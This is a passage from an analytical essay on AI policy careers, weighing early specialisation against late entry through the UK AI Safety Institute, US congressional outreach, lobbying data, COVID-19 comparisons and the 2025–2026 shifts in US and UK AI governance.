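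The British government had very little AI expertise to draw on. In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that when he arrived the technology department employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the minister, Michelle Donelan. Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in July. Britain had hardly any early entrants, if that means people working in the responsible department before the policy window opened.

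The official reports and published biographies give a fairly clear picture of where the main figures came from.

| Person | Role | Earlier work | Career in AI governance before 2022? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ian Hogarth | chair of the Taskforce, then of the Institute | founding and investing in technology companies | no, though he had written about AI and national power |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups | no |
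| Nitarshan Rajkumar | adviser to the minister | AI research | no clear evidence |
| Jade Leung | joined in October 2023, later chief technology officer | AI governance at Oxford, then at OpenAI | yes |
| Rumman Chowdhury | worked with the Taskforce on harms to society | evaluating the social effects of AI | yes, on present harms |
| Geoffrey Irving | research director of the Institute | technical AI safety research at leading companies | no, a technical career |

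The two most prominent jobs went to men from business. Clifford also chaired ARIA, a new government agency that funds ambitious research, and the UK government presented his roles as a way of coordinating its work on advanced AI. He had been appointed to ARIA in 2022, so ministers trusted him before ChatGPT, but they did so because of his record with start-ups and science funding. Bordelon reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, which may describe the outlook of some staff and advisers but is a poor description of who was in charge.

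Leung is the clearest early entrant. She had helped to build the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and then led OpenAI's work on governing very advanced AI. Hogarth, quoted in *On the UK Summit*, said her work there included regulation, international governance and safety protocols. She had evidently chosen the field because of advanced AI, years before most governments were interested. But she had built her career capital in a university and a company, and she joined the government only a month before the summit, after the window had opened and the government had decided to create the Taskforce and hold a summit.

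Leung's effect is easier to see in what the organisation became. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report from October, announced her arrival and Chowdhury's and said that the research team had tripled in seven weeks. It measured the team by its combined experience with advanced AI, which came to 150 years. By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had made Leung its chief technology officer. It said that she had "already created enormous value", but an employer announcing its recruits is likely to praise them.

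Hiring was the hard part. Hogarth said that in the summer of 2023 one potential recruit doubted the government would ever get someone like Irving, a well-known safety researcher, but it did. The government needed people who could test advanced models, and in 2023 many of them already worked on AI safety. Without that community, the Institute would have found fewer qualified researchers and probably started more slowly. It benefited from people having taken the problem seriously early, but most of them had been doing research, and very few had been working in Whitehall.

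The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Its text, quoted in *After the Summit* (2023), covers fairness, bias and privacy as well as the unforeseen dangers of more capable systems. Many of the countries also agreed to work together on testing advanced models for risks to security and society, according to Linklaters' *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety*. At the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over from the Taskforce.

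Britain would probably have held some international meeting on AI even if GovAI had never existed. The G7 published principles for AI the same week as the summit, the United Nations created an advisory body, and Biden signed his order two days before the summit. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in something after leaving the EU, and no other country had yet taken the lead on AI safety. It is less clear that the meeting would have focused on the most advanced models or produced a permanent body to test them. Those choices reflect a view of the problem that researchers at GovAI and similar groups had been developing for years.

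GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* describes 2023 as a moment "for which we have been preparing for years". The claim about preparation is fair, since the organisation had recognised the potential importance of general-purpose AI nearly a decade earlier and one of its early leaders was now running the technical side of a government institute. The claim is much weaker as evidence of influence, because an organisation that depends on donations has good reason to present a busy year as the one it had prepared for. Sunak gave Hogarth and Clifford, who had made no such preparation, the authority to decide what the new body would do.

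## Whether an early start beat a late one

Hogarth and Clifford, two businessmen, took charge of Britain's new AI body after the policy window had opened. Their example challenges the career advice of 2017, since it suggests that perhaps nobody needed to spend years getting ready. The rival idea, that a quick learner can join late and still have influence, has gained support as more people expect very advanced AI within a few years. The dispute is mainly about premise 3, that trust, seniority and contacts take years to build.

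### The case for speed over seniority

By the middle of 2026, some people in effective altruism were arguing that the usual way of planning a career no longer made sense. Someone who spends six years on a doctorate assumes that the field will still exist at the end and still reward what they have learned. This assumption fails if AI systems can soon do all the work of AI research, a point known as recursive self-improvement because each system could then help build a better one. People making this argument thought that point was probably about four years away, with roughly a 10% chance of it becoming possible within one year. They thought people should plan for the years before it, since nobody could plan a career for the world that followed.

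They also expected impact to be uneven. In ordinary times, an official might do a fairly steady amount of good each year, which would add up to a lot over a long career. In the years just before advanced AI, a few policy windows might account for most of what a person ever achieved, and work done for one window might be out of date by the next. They advised people to prepare broadly, get close to the places where windows open, and stay free enough to drop other work when one did. The plan still included drafting laws and building coalitions, as well as befriending people who would later have to make decisions quickly.

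Some of the advice was practical. Newcomers should find people who became influential within a year or two and learn what they did week by week. They should try many small projects and give recent advice more weight than old advice. They should also retry failed ideas, because an office that ignored a proposal in March 2026 might welcome it in August.

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on timing. Suppose someone has 30 working years left and can achieve 2 units of good a year by starting now. A doctorate would take six years, during which they achieve nothing, and raise the figure to 3 units a year for the remaining 24. In ordinary times the doctorate wins, by 72 units to 60. If only the next four years count, the doctorate is worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance of that. If those four years are no more important than any others, an early start yields 8 units in them,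 and it is the better choice when

8*p* + 60(1 − *p*) > 72(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 60%. But if a whole career's worth of influence is packed into the four years, the 8 becomes 60 and the threshold falls to about 17%. So a person who thinks advanced AI is probably decades away may still have reason to skip the doctorate, provided they think the decisions made just before it will matter enough. The numbers are illustrative, and they ignore the good that a student can do while studying.

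That is an argument against slow preparation, but it does not show that someone with hardly any preparation can be effective. For that, its supporters relied on experience. They had seen people who knew very little about policy become leading experts in a niche, and contribute significantly, within 12 months. They explained this by saying that AI policy consists of many small problems, some so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some so narrow that one person can read nearly everything about them in a few months.

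This is plausible as an account of expertise. If the specialists in a niche began two years before a newcomer, the newcomer will have a third of their experience after one year. If they began twenty years before, the figure is about 5%. The argument is less plausible for contacts, because the senior staff of a congressional committee have known one another for much longer than any of these niches has existed. The claim about 12 months also came without names, and without a count of the people who tried the same thing and failed.

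### What 80,000 Hours advises now

80,000 Hours has moved part of the way towards this view. In November 2025 it still told readers to build expertise and connections early, because someone who switches to a subject only when a window opens "may be too late to make a big impact", and it recommended ordinary entry-level jobs. An intern in Congress spends much of the time answering phones and won't get to specialise in AI, but learns how an office works and meets people who may matter later.

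The charity made an exception for readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years. It advised them to focus on AI sooner, and to choose a short or part-time master's course over a law degree or a doctorate. It also suggested fellowships, as well as congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and may bring faster promotion. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours was giving similar advice to readers in general. It told them to avoid paths with slow prerequisites such as doctorates, and said this applied especially to those who expected key decisions soon.

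For AI careers as a whole, 80,000 Hours recommends moving even faster. Its *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends that people with some work experience typically spend 20 to 200 hours (at most five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply for jobs. The reason, the charity's co-founder says in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, is that AI research could be automated within a few years, which would change what people should do with their careers.

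Government may not have changed its hiring to match. 80,000 Hours notes in its review of federal careers that agencies often require or strongly prefer a master's degree, law degree or doctorate for senior roles, and that White House jobs often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. Under President Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees. Most White House staff arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank, although strong contacts and proven expertise can sometimes make up for missing credentials.

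A person who follows the faster advice may therefore reach a congressional office in a year but give up some chance of reaching the White House. That loss matters if the next window is a sudden crisis, because 80,000 Hours considers the White House one of the few parts of government that could respond within hours.

80,000 Hours and the advocates of speed agree on much, including the value of contacts and the danger of aiming at a single job. They differ most over people who have done nothing before a window opens. 80,000 Hours thinks such people may well be too late, while the advocates of speed think a year of hard work may be enough.

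### Six people with AI posts in 2023

The careers of people who held AI posts in 2023 offer a rough test. The table lists the three officials who feature most in accounts of President Biden's executive order and three of the main figures in Britain's Taskforce and summit. "Entered policy" means a first job in government or in research meant to inform it.

| Person | Entered policy | Post in 2023 | Years since entering |
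| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bruce Reed | 1985, as a speechwriter for Senator Al Gore | White House deputy chief of staff, leading the work on AI | 38 |
| Arati Prabhakar | 1986, at the Pentagon's research agency | the president's science adviser | 37 |
| Ben Buchanan | about 2016, as a researcher | White House special adviser on AI | about 7 |
| Jade Leung | about 2018, as a researcher at Oxford | technical specialist at the Taskforce | about 5 |
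| Matt Clifford | 2022, as chair of a research funding agency | the prime minister's representative for the summit | 1 |
| Ian Hogarth | 2023 | chair of the Taskforce | 0 |

Only Buchanan and Leung had spent years on AI policy, and both got jobs that depended on knowing the subject. The other four had wider authority and had earned trust through other work, Reed and Prabhakar in government and Clifford and Hogarth in business. Leaders seem to have put people they already trusted in charge, then relied on specialists for knowledge of AI. In this sample, an early start in AI policy led to important posts, but not to the most powerful ones.

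The country matters too. The two people with the least time in policy were both British, and Britain was setting up a new body, so an outsider could start at the top. The White House already had a science office and a large policy staff, so an American equivalent of Hogarth would have had to displace somebody.

None of the six took a junior civil service job and waited for promotion. This is weak evidence against that route, because accounts of big decisions seldom name mid-level agency staff. Choosing prominent people also skews the sample towards senior ones.

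A more serious gap is that the sample leaves out people who never got a post. Suppose 200 people had prepared for AI policy and two of them reached posts like Buchanan's and Leung's. Suppose also that 10,000 people in business would have accepted a post like Hogarth's or Clifford's, and two of them got one. The chances would be 1 in 100 for the people who prepared and 1 in 5,000 for the business people, a fifty-fold advantage for an early start. If only 200 business people were realistic candidates, there would be no advantage. Nobody has counted either group, so the sample shows which routes were possible but not how likely each was to work.

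Some early starts failed. One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, recalled being among the first to go to Washington over AI, in 2018, and doing badly because they lacked social skills. Another knew someone who had started early and was gaining influence in government, but left to do research because people in AI governance had almost nothing to ask the government for.

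### What a newcomer found in Congress

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, is the fullest account of a late start. Akash began working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Akash had written for a student political magazine but had done little policy work. In May and June, Akash held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers, many of them arranged through a mass email to people who handled technology policy.

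Before going, Akash consulted 10 to 20 people who already worked in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, so they had not used their head start in Congress. Many called such meetings important and neglected, but one fairly prominent person told Akash not to hold them. A commenter explained that those who did talk to policymakers had focused on the executive branch, which fits what happened with the chip controls and the executive order.

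Akash expected staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction but found them curious. They had perhaps a hundred other priorities and were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Because staffers are supposed to be polite to visitors, Akash looked at what they did afterwards. Some sent drafts that their offices were working on or made introductions to colleagues, and Akash met two members of Congress this way. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a large part in somebody else's. Akash counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help move legislation. That is 6% to 8% of the meetings, and Akash thought finding those four was probably most of what the trip achieved.

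This counts against premise 4, that officials turn to people they already know. In the spring of 2023, many staffers didn't know anyone who understood advanced AI, so a stranger could become one of their contacts within weeks. *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk* records that staff of the Center for AI Policy, another group of outsiders, met more than 50 congressional staffers while drafting their model bill, so Akash was not simply lucky.

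Such access brought little power. Akash mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Committee chairs largely decide which bills a committee discusses. One commenter thought that congressional staffers now spend much of their time making interest groups feel heard, and that Akash had done well to find a few who could do more. Akash came away thinking that it was very hard to get Congress to do anything, since a bill can die at many stages. The Center for AI Policy's bill failed.

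Many staffers asked whether Akash had a draft bill, and Akash did not. Someone with experience would have brought one, along with a one-page summary and some business cards. Akash learned this during the trip and later helped the Center for AI Policy with its drafting, so inexperience set Akash back only a few weeks.

It is less clear whether the people who had started earlier could have supplied a better bill. Muehlhauser thought that research had made it possible to recommend policies. One commenter attributed the change mainly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suddenly had officials asking for suggestions. Akash suspected that people were mostly sharing thoughts they already had, and pointed out that putting "licensing" on a list of ideas is much less than writing the text of a law. If Akash was right, people had developed useful ideas in the years before the window but had not drafted the legislation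 needed to turn those ideas into an advantage.

Akash's most influential work in 2023 may have been helping to draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Akash had expected little from the statement, but afterwards guessed that it had more than 100 times the impact of many other things Akash did. This is a good example of how one piece of work can have far more impact than others, and of how hard it is to plan for that.

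Congress was more familiar with some questions about AI than others. Anna Lenhart, a former House staffer who had worked on technology policy for several years, said that Congress had "been talking about [AI] harms forever", according to George Washington University's *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023). Someone arriving in 2023 to talk about algorithmic bias would have found people who already knew the arguments. Congressional staff were also learning quickly about the newer systems. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) reports that 28 of them attended a three-day workshop that summer. A newcomer whose main advantage is knowing more than the staff therefore has limited time to use it.

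### How companies used the same window

Technology companies had far more to spend on a late start than Akash did. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in the largest companies. They use Kingdon's framework to argue that these companies exert influence within and across all the streams, mainly to serve their own interests. The paper adds a technology stream to the usual three because the companies also control the technology that governments are trying to regulate.

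Lobbying records show when companies and other organisations acted. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, searched lobbyists' disclosures to the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) gives the counts.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
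| Lobbyists who worked on AI | 1,311 | 1,269 | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Clients lobbying on AI | 315 | 283 | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Pairs of lobbyist and client | 1,669 | 1,617 | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 |

The figures count any lobbyist whose work involved AI at least once in the year, so they measure how many people worked on the subject, not how much they worked on it. The last row counts a lobbyist once for each client, so it also captures existing AI lobbyists taking on more clients. All rows are flat until 2022. In 2023 the number of clients nearly doubled and the number of lobbyist-client pairs more than doubled. Businesses with billions at stake had not built up their AI lobbying in advance, whether because they didn't foresee the window or because they knew they could hire quickly once it opened.

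The people they hired were probably not new to Washington. Between 2022 and 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 878, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 250. Most likely, several hundred experienced lobbyists added AI to their existing work, though the figures don't prove this because some newcomers may have replaced lobbyists who left. The experienced lobbyists already had contacts from years of work on subjects such as tax or health, and now needed to learn enough about AI to represent a client.

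This is better evidence than six careers, and it supports the same conclusion. Contacts took years to build but were useful for a new subject, while people could gain a working knowledge of AI later. For an individual, that favours starting in a general policy job, as 80,000 Hours advises, over specialising in AI straight away. But while a lobbyist can argue a client's case after a few briefings, noticing a policy trap before anyone else probably takes a much deeper understanding of the technology.

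An organisation can also buy contacts that an individual would have to build. Green-Lowe had urged advocates to do this, and companies did it on a much larger scale. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in the table. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. In a second paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh coin that term for companies that play roles across every stream and stage of policymaking. Taeihagh and his colleagues had expected more clashes between these companies and governments than they found, according to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

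Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbying has effectively throttled federal regulation. Their counts can't establish that, because companies also hire more lobbyists when legislators threaten to regulate them, and because the companies disagreed about what they wanted, for example on licensing.

The lobbyist counts do show how quickly a subject gets crowded. When Akash sent that mass email, staffers had too few people to ask about AI. Someone sending the same email in 2025 would have competed with well over twice as many lobbyists as in 2022. Starting late was easier in the first months of the window than two years later, at least for anyone offering a general introduction to AI. It may still be easy in a niche that has only just appeared.

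### What COVID-19 rewarded

Both sides cite the pandemic. 80,000 Hours writes that COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight, though it names none of them. The advocates of speed reply that the people who mattered most in March 2020 were not necessarily the best-credentialed epidemiologists. Some had spent years writing pandemic plans, but others had made no special preparation and were well placed and quick.

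Several well-known careers support 80,000 Hours' argument for starting early. Anthony Fauci, the most prominent medical adviser in the United States, had directed the government's infectious disease institute since 1984. Robert Kadlec, who had worked on biological defence under George W. Bush, and Peter Marks, the government's chief vaccine regulator, proposed the crash programme that became Operation Warp Speed. Government scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, which helped them and the company Moderna design a vaccine within days of seeing the Covid-19 virus's genome. But "overnight" is misleading for Fauci, Kadlec and Marks, who already held senior posts when the virus appeared.

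Other cases favour acting quickly over starting early. Youyang Gu, a data scientist with no background in epidemiology, built a forecasting model in spring 2020, and the Centers for Disease Control soon published his forecasts alongside those of university teams. In May, the British government asked Kate Bingham to chair its Vaccine Taskforce, which signed contracts for several vaccines before regulators had approved any. Bingham was new to government but had invested in biotechnology for almost thirty years. When Britain set up its AI taskforce in 2023, the government said it was modelled on Bingham's and again chose an investor to lead it.

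Carter Mecher's experience fits neither account well. Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, had helped write the Bush administration's pandemic plan. Early in 2020 he warned other officials by email that the coronavirus would spread widely, and pressed for school closures. He had the expertise and knew the right people, but his office could not make the decision, and the government did not act for weeks.

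These famous cases are not a fair sample, so they cannot show whether specialists or newcomers mattered more often. They do suggest that who mattered depended on how soon a decision had to follow the shock. In the first weeks, almost everyone with influence over the American response was already in their jobs, but by May there was time to bring in somebody like Bingham.

The AI window of 2023 moved slowly by comparison. Hogarth took up his post more than six months after ChatGPT's release, and President Biden signed the executive order after eleven months. That gave an able outsider barely enough time to learn the subject. Someone who started on the day of the release and needed the full 12 months to become an expert would have been ready a month after the order. Congress has sometimes acted faster on much older problems. In 1906, it passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair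 published *The Jungle*, his novel about the Chicago stockyards.

The advocates of speed expect the coming windows to resemble March 2020 more than the summer of 2023, with governments reacting to one crisis after another. If they are right, they have good reason to tell people not to begin a six-year doctorate, and equally good reason to want people to work in the relevant offices, or know the people who do, before the next crisis starts.

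## Whether the influence lasted when governments changed

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day, 448 days after Biden signed it. Most of the people who had worked on the order in the White House left when Biden did. The writers who recommended government careers had thought more about how to gain influence than about how much of it would survive an election, although 80,000 Hours had warned that appointees depend on their party.

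### What the Trump administration undid in 2025

Revoking the order ended the duty to report on powerful models, which had barely begun. The Commerce Department had questioned developers once and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. Work that agencies had already completed was harder to cancel. Anyone could still use their technical guidance, and in April 2025 Trump's budget office told agencies to keep the chief AI officers that Biden's officials had required them to appoint.

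The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice but has kept much of its work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties, which include testing models for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, assessing Chinese systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

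The testing continued. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit the new administration. In July 2026 CyberScoop described the centre as a key hub for assessing threats from AI. An international network of such institutes also continued under a new name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the centre only got the name CAISI seven months later.

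Leadership was less stable. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Fall had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term, so there was little reason to doubt his loyalty, but he resigned after about three months. His departure left the centre without a permanent head just as Washington was rethinking how to police advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head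 of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

The administration both tightened and loosened the chip controls. In May 2025 it withdrew Biden's last export rule, which would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Washington Examiner probably means this rule when it says that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", because the October 2022 controls stayed in force. In April 2025 officials had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with those controls, but that summer they allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, a chip the 2022 controls had barred from sale to China. Nvidia's newest chips and the most advanced chipmaking equipment remained off limits.

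The administration thus loosened the chip ban, which probably owed most to the CSET alumni, and kept the equipment controls, which would probably have existed without them. But the argument continues. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes members of both parties attacking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026 over chips that had allegedly reached China through another company.

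| Measure | Undone | Still in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order of October 2023 | the reporting duty and the order's legal force | published guidance, chief AI officers |
| US AI Safety Institute | its name, its first leaders and the emphasis on safety | model testing, agreements with developers, joint work with Britain |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | the ban on selling China some powerful chips | limits on the newest chips and on chipmaking equipment |

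The surviving work suited the new administration's own aims. Officials who wanted to beat China had a use for people who could test Chinese models, but not for a reporting rule associated with Biden. Buchanan and Chhabra had justified much of their work by competition with China, and that argument remained more influential after they left office than arguments about safety did.

### Britain kept its institute

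Labour won the British general election of July 2024, eight months after the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. The new government kept the institute and its technical leaders. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This change of emphasis was similar to the American one but much milder. The British and American institutes still work together, and NIST lists a joint exercise among its publications for the summer of 2026.

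British civil servants normally stay when ministers change, which helped the institute survive. But Labour also did not oppose the institute, whereas the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. No statute protected the institute, so a British government that wanted to abolish it could have done so. The British case is therefore stronger evidence for the value of agreement between parties in preserving an institution than for the value of civil service rules.

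Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. People who had entered government early had helped build a body that could find dangerous abilities in a model, but that body still had no legal power to stop a company from releasing that model.

### Where the early entrants went

Nearly all the Americans involved in the chip controls and the executive order were outside government by the time AI returned to the top of the policy agenda in 2026.

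| Person | Earlier government role | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | university professor |
| Tarun Chhabra | head of technology at the NSC | Anthropic |
| Saif Khan | White House and Commerce Department | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Chris McGuire | State Department and NSC | Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank |
| Jason Matheny | White House, until 2022 | head of RAND |
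| Bruce Reed | White House deputy chief of staff | Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group |
| Jade Leung | technology chief of the British institute | also the prime minister's adviser on AI, from 2025 |
| Logan Graham | adviser to Boris Johnson as prime minister | Anthropic |
| Michael Kratsios | chief technology officer in Trump's first term | director of the White House science office, from 2025 |

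Kratsios, who had no connection to effective altruism, worked on the government's first AI strategy in 2019, spent the Biden years at the company Scale AI, and then returned to government in a more senior post. His career matched the path the career guides recommended, except that he favoured light regulation. This suggests that early positioning can also work for people who oppose the policies the guides were meant to advance.

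Kratsios's career and Buchanan's also bear out the warning about party. Buchanan was in office for the decisions of 2022 and 2023 but not for those of 2026, and the reverse was true of Kratsios. This had little to do with how much either man knew about AI. An appointee can prepare for years and still miss a policy window because the other party won the presidency.

A career post was supposed to avoid that risk, and for Leung it did. She joined the British government under a Conservative prime minister, and a Labour one promoted her. In the United States, the protection depended on length of service. In February 2025 the administration began dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly in their first or second year and have little right of appeal. They included many of the AI specialists whom agencies had recruited since 2023. Someone who had entered the civil service in 2018 would have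 finished probation long before. The guides had not stressed this advantage of starting early. It may not last, because the administration also moved to make it easier to dismiss people in about 50,000 career posts connected with policy.

Leaving government did not always end a person's influence. Matheny still runs RAND, which advised on the 2023 order from outside government. But companies gained the most obvious benefit. Kelly and Chhabra both went to Anthropic, which has its own commercial interests and now benefits from their knowledge of how agencies work. Moving from a company into government was much harder. 80,000 Hours had expected such moves to be fairly easy, but in 2026 the government rejected Burns, a well-qualified candidate, apparently because of where he had worked.

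### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

States had passed far more AI laws than Congress, so in 2025 technology companies and their allies in Washington tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. It included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states that kept regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money.

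Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Child safety groups, musicians and AI safety organisations joined them for their own reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, cared about her state's law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned the deal within about a day as its opponents protested. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

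Senators were less united than the margin implies, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once the deal had collapsed. Still, defeating it required many Republicans to resist a measure that the White House and the largest technology companies supported, and people worried about extinction could not have persuaded them alone. Governors wanted to keep their powers, and Blackburn wanted to protect the music industry. AI safety groups had allies because the measure threatened so many people.

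Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the act Congress passed dealt with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, but did not override state laws. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which was as far as he could go without Congress.

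Few early entrants held federal office during either fight. Advocates of government careers can fairly reply that a sympathetic official might have stopped the idea before it reached a bill. But governors and attorneys general keep their jobs when a new president takes office, and the coalition protected a policy from an administration that opposed it, which Biden's well-placed advisers had not managed to do.

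### A pessimistic assessment from April 2026

By early 2026, some people in AI safety thought their plans for influencing governments had failed. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts published on LessWrong in April, describes what its author took to be the community's plan in 2024. Companies would promise to stop building more powerful systems if tests found certain dangers, which would give researchers time to use fairly capable AI systems to help solve the remaining technical and political problems. One reader objected that this had been the plan of one part of the field, and that others had worked on different ones.

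*Have we already lost?* finds that the promises did not hold up. Several companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic loosened its own. AI also progressed so fast that nobody could rule out the near-complete automation of programming by 2028. The author recalls watching the American election results in November 2024 and concluding that AI governance was now "on hard mode". The new administration revoked or opposed many of the measures that had seemed promising, and some of its members regarded AI safety as a plot by Anthropic to get favourable regulation. By then, so much of the community's talent had gone to Anthropic that the author doubted whether the community still existed independently of the company. A reader thought this was exaggerated, particularly for people working on policy.

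Another reader also blamed the community. The reader argued that when researchers found a kind of racial bias in AI models that angered conservatives, Anthropic could have gained credibility on the right by taking up the issue and fixing it, but nobody did. If that is correct, the trust the community had spent years earning in government came mostly from one side.

*Have we already lost?* nevertheless answers no, pointing out that most government AI safety institutes still exist and many have grown. The American public remains very sceptical of AI, though more because of jobs and electricity than extinction. Once-abstract dangers were also becoming concrete, which made people more reasonable about them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes a more favourable view of the law. It reports signs of agreement on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, despite Washington's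 hostility to state regulation. Most of that progress came from states, so anyone's seniority in a federal agency contributed little to it.

Richard Ngo, who in 2018 wanted trusted advisers in place for when governments panicked, has also written a retrospective. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* discusses it and quotes a list, apparently Ngo's, of current strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. The first is trying to persuade the American government to take very advanced AI much more seriously.

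### How AI returned to the agenda in 2026

Anthropic changed Washington's attitude in April 2026 by announcing Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to that announcement. The change was clearest among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security.

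At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may refuse, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Biden's order had required companies to report their own test results. Trump's order is voluntary but asks for more, since officials get to examine the models themselves. Under either order, someone in government has to know how to test a model, and the institute created in 2023 had been learning to do that for over two years.

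Within two weeks the government had shown that it could do more than ask. Anthropic's newest models went offline in June after a dispute that Willison (2026) describes as a matter of export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to personality clashes. A White House official complained that Anthropic could not communicate effectively and said that "our hands were tied", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models. So personal trust mattered in 2026, as the case for early positioning had predicted, but the company that employed the most people from the AI safety community had too little of it. Logan Graham, a former adviser to Boris Johnson who now leads Anthropic's team for finding dangerous abilities in its models, was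 among the staff due to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June.

After more incidents over the summer, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in September asking the Senate for binding safety standards, independent audits and continued freedom for states to pass their own laws (ARI, 2026). The letter cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers. Its signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which Reed had joined after the White House. Much of the 2025 coalition had moved from defending state laws to asking for federal ones.

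The White House responded with a framework for testing models, which it finished in August but had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

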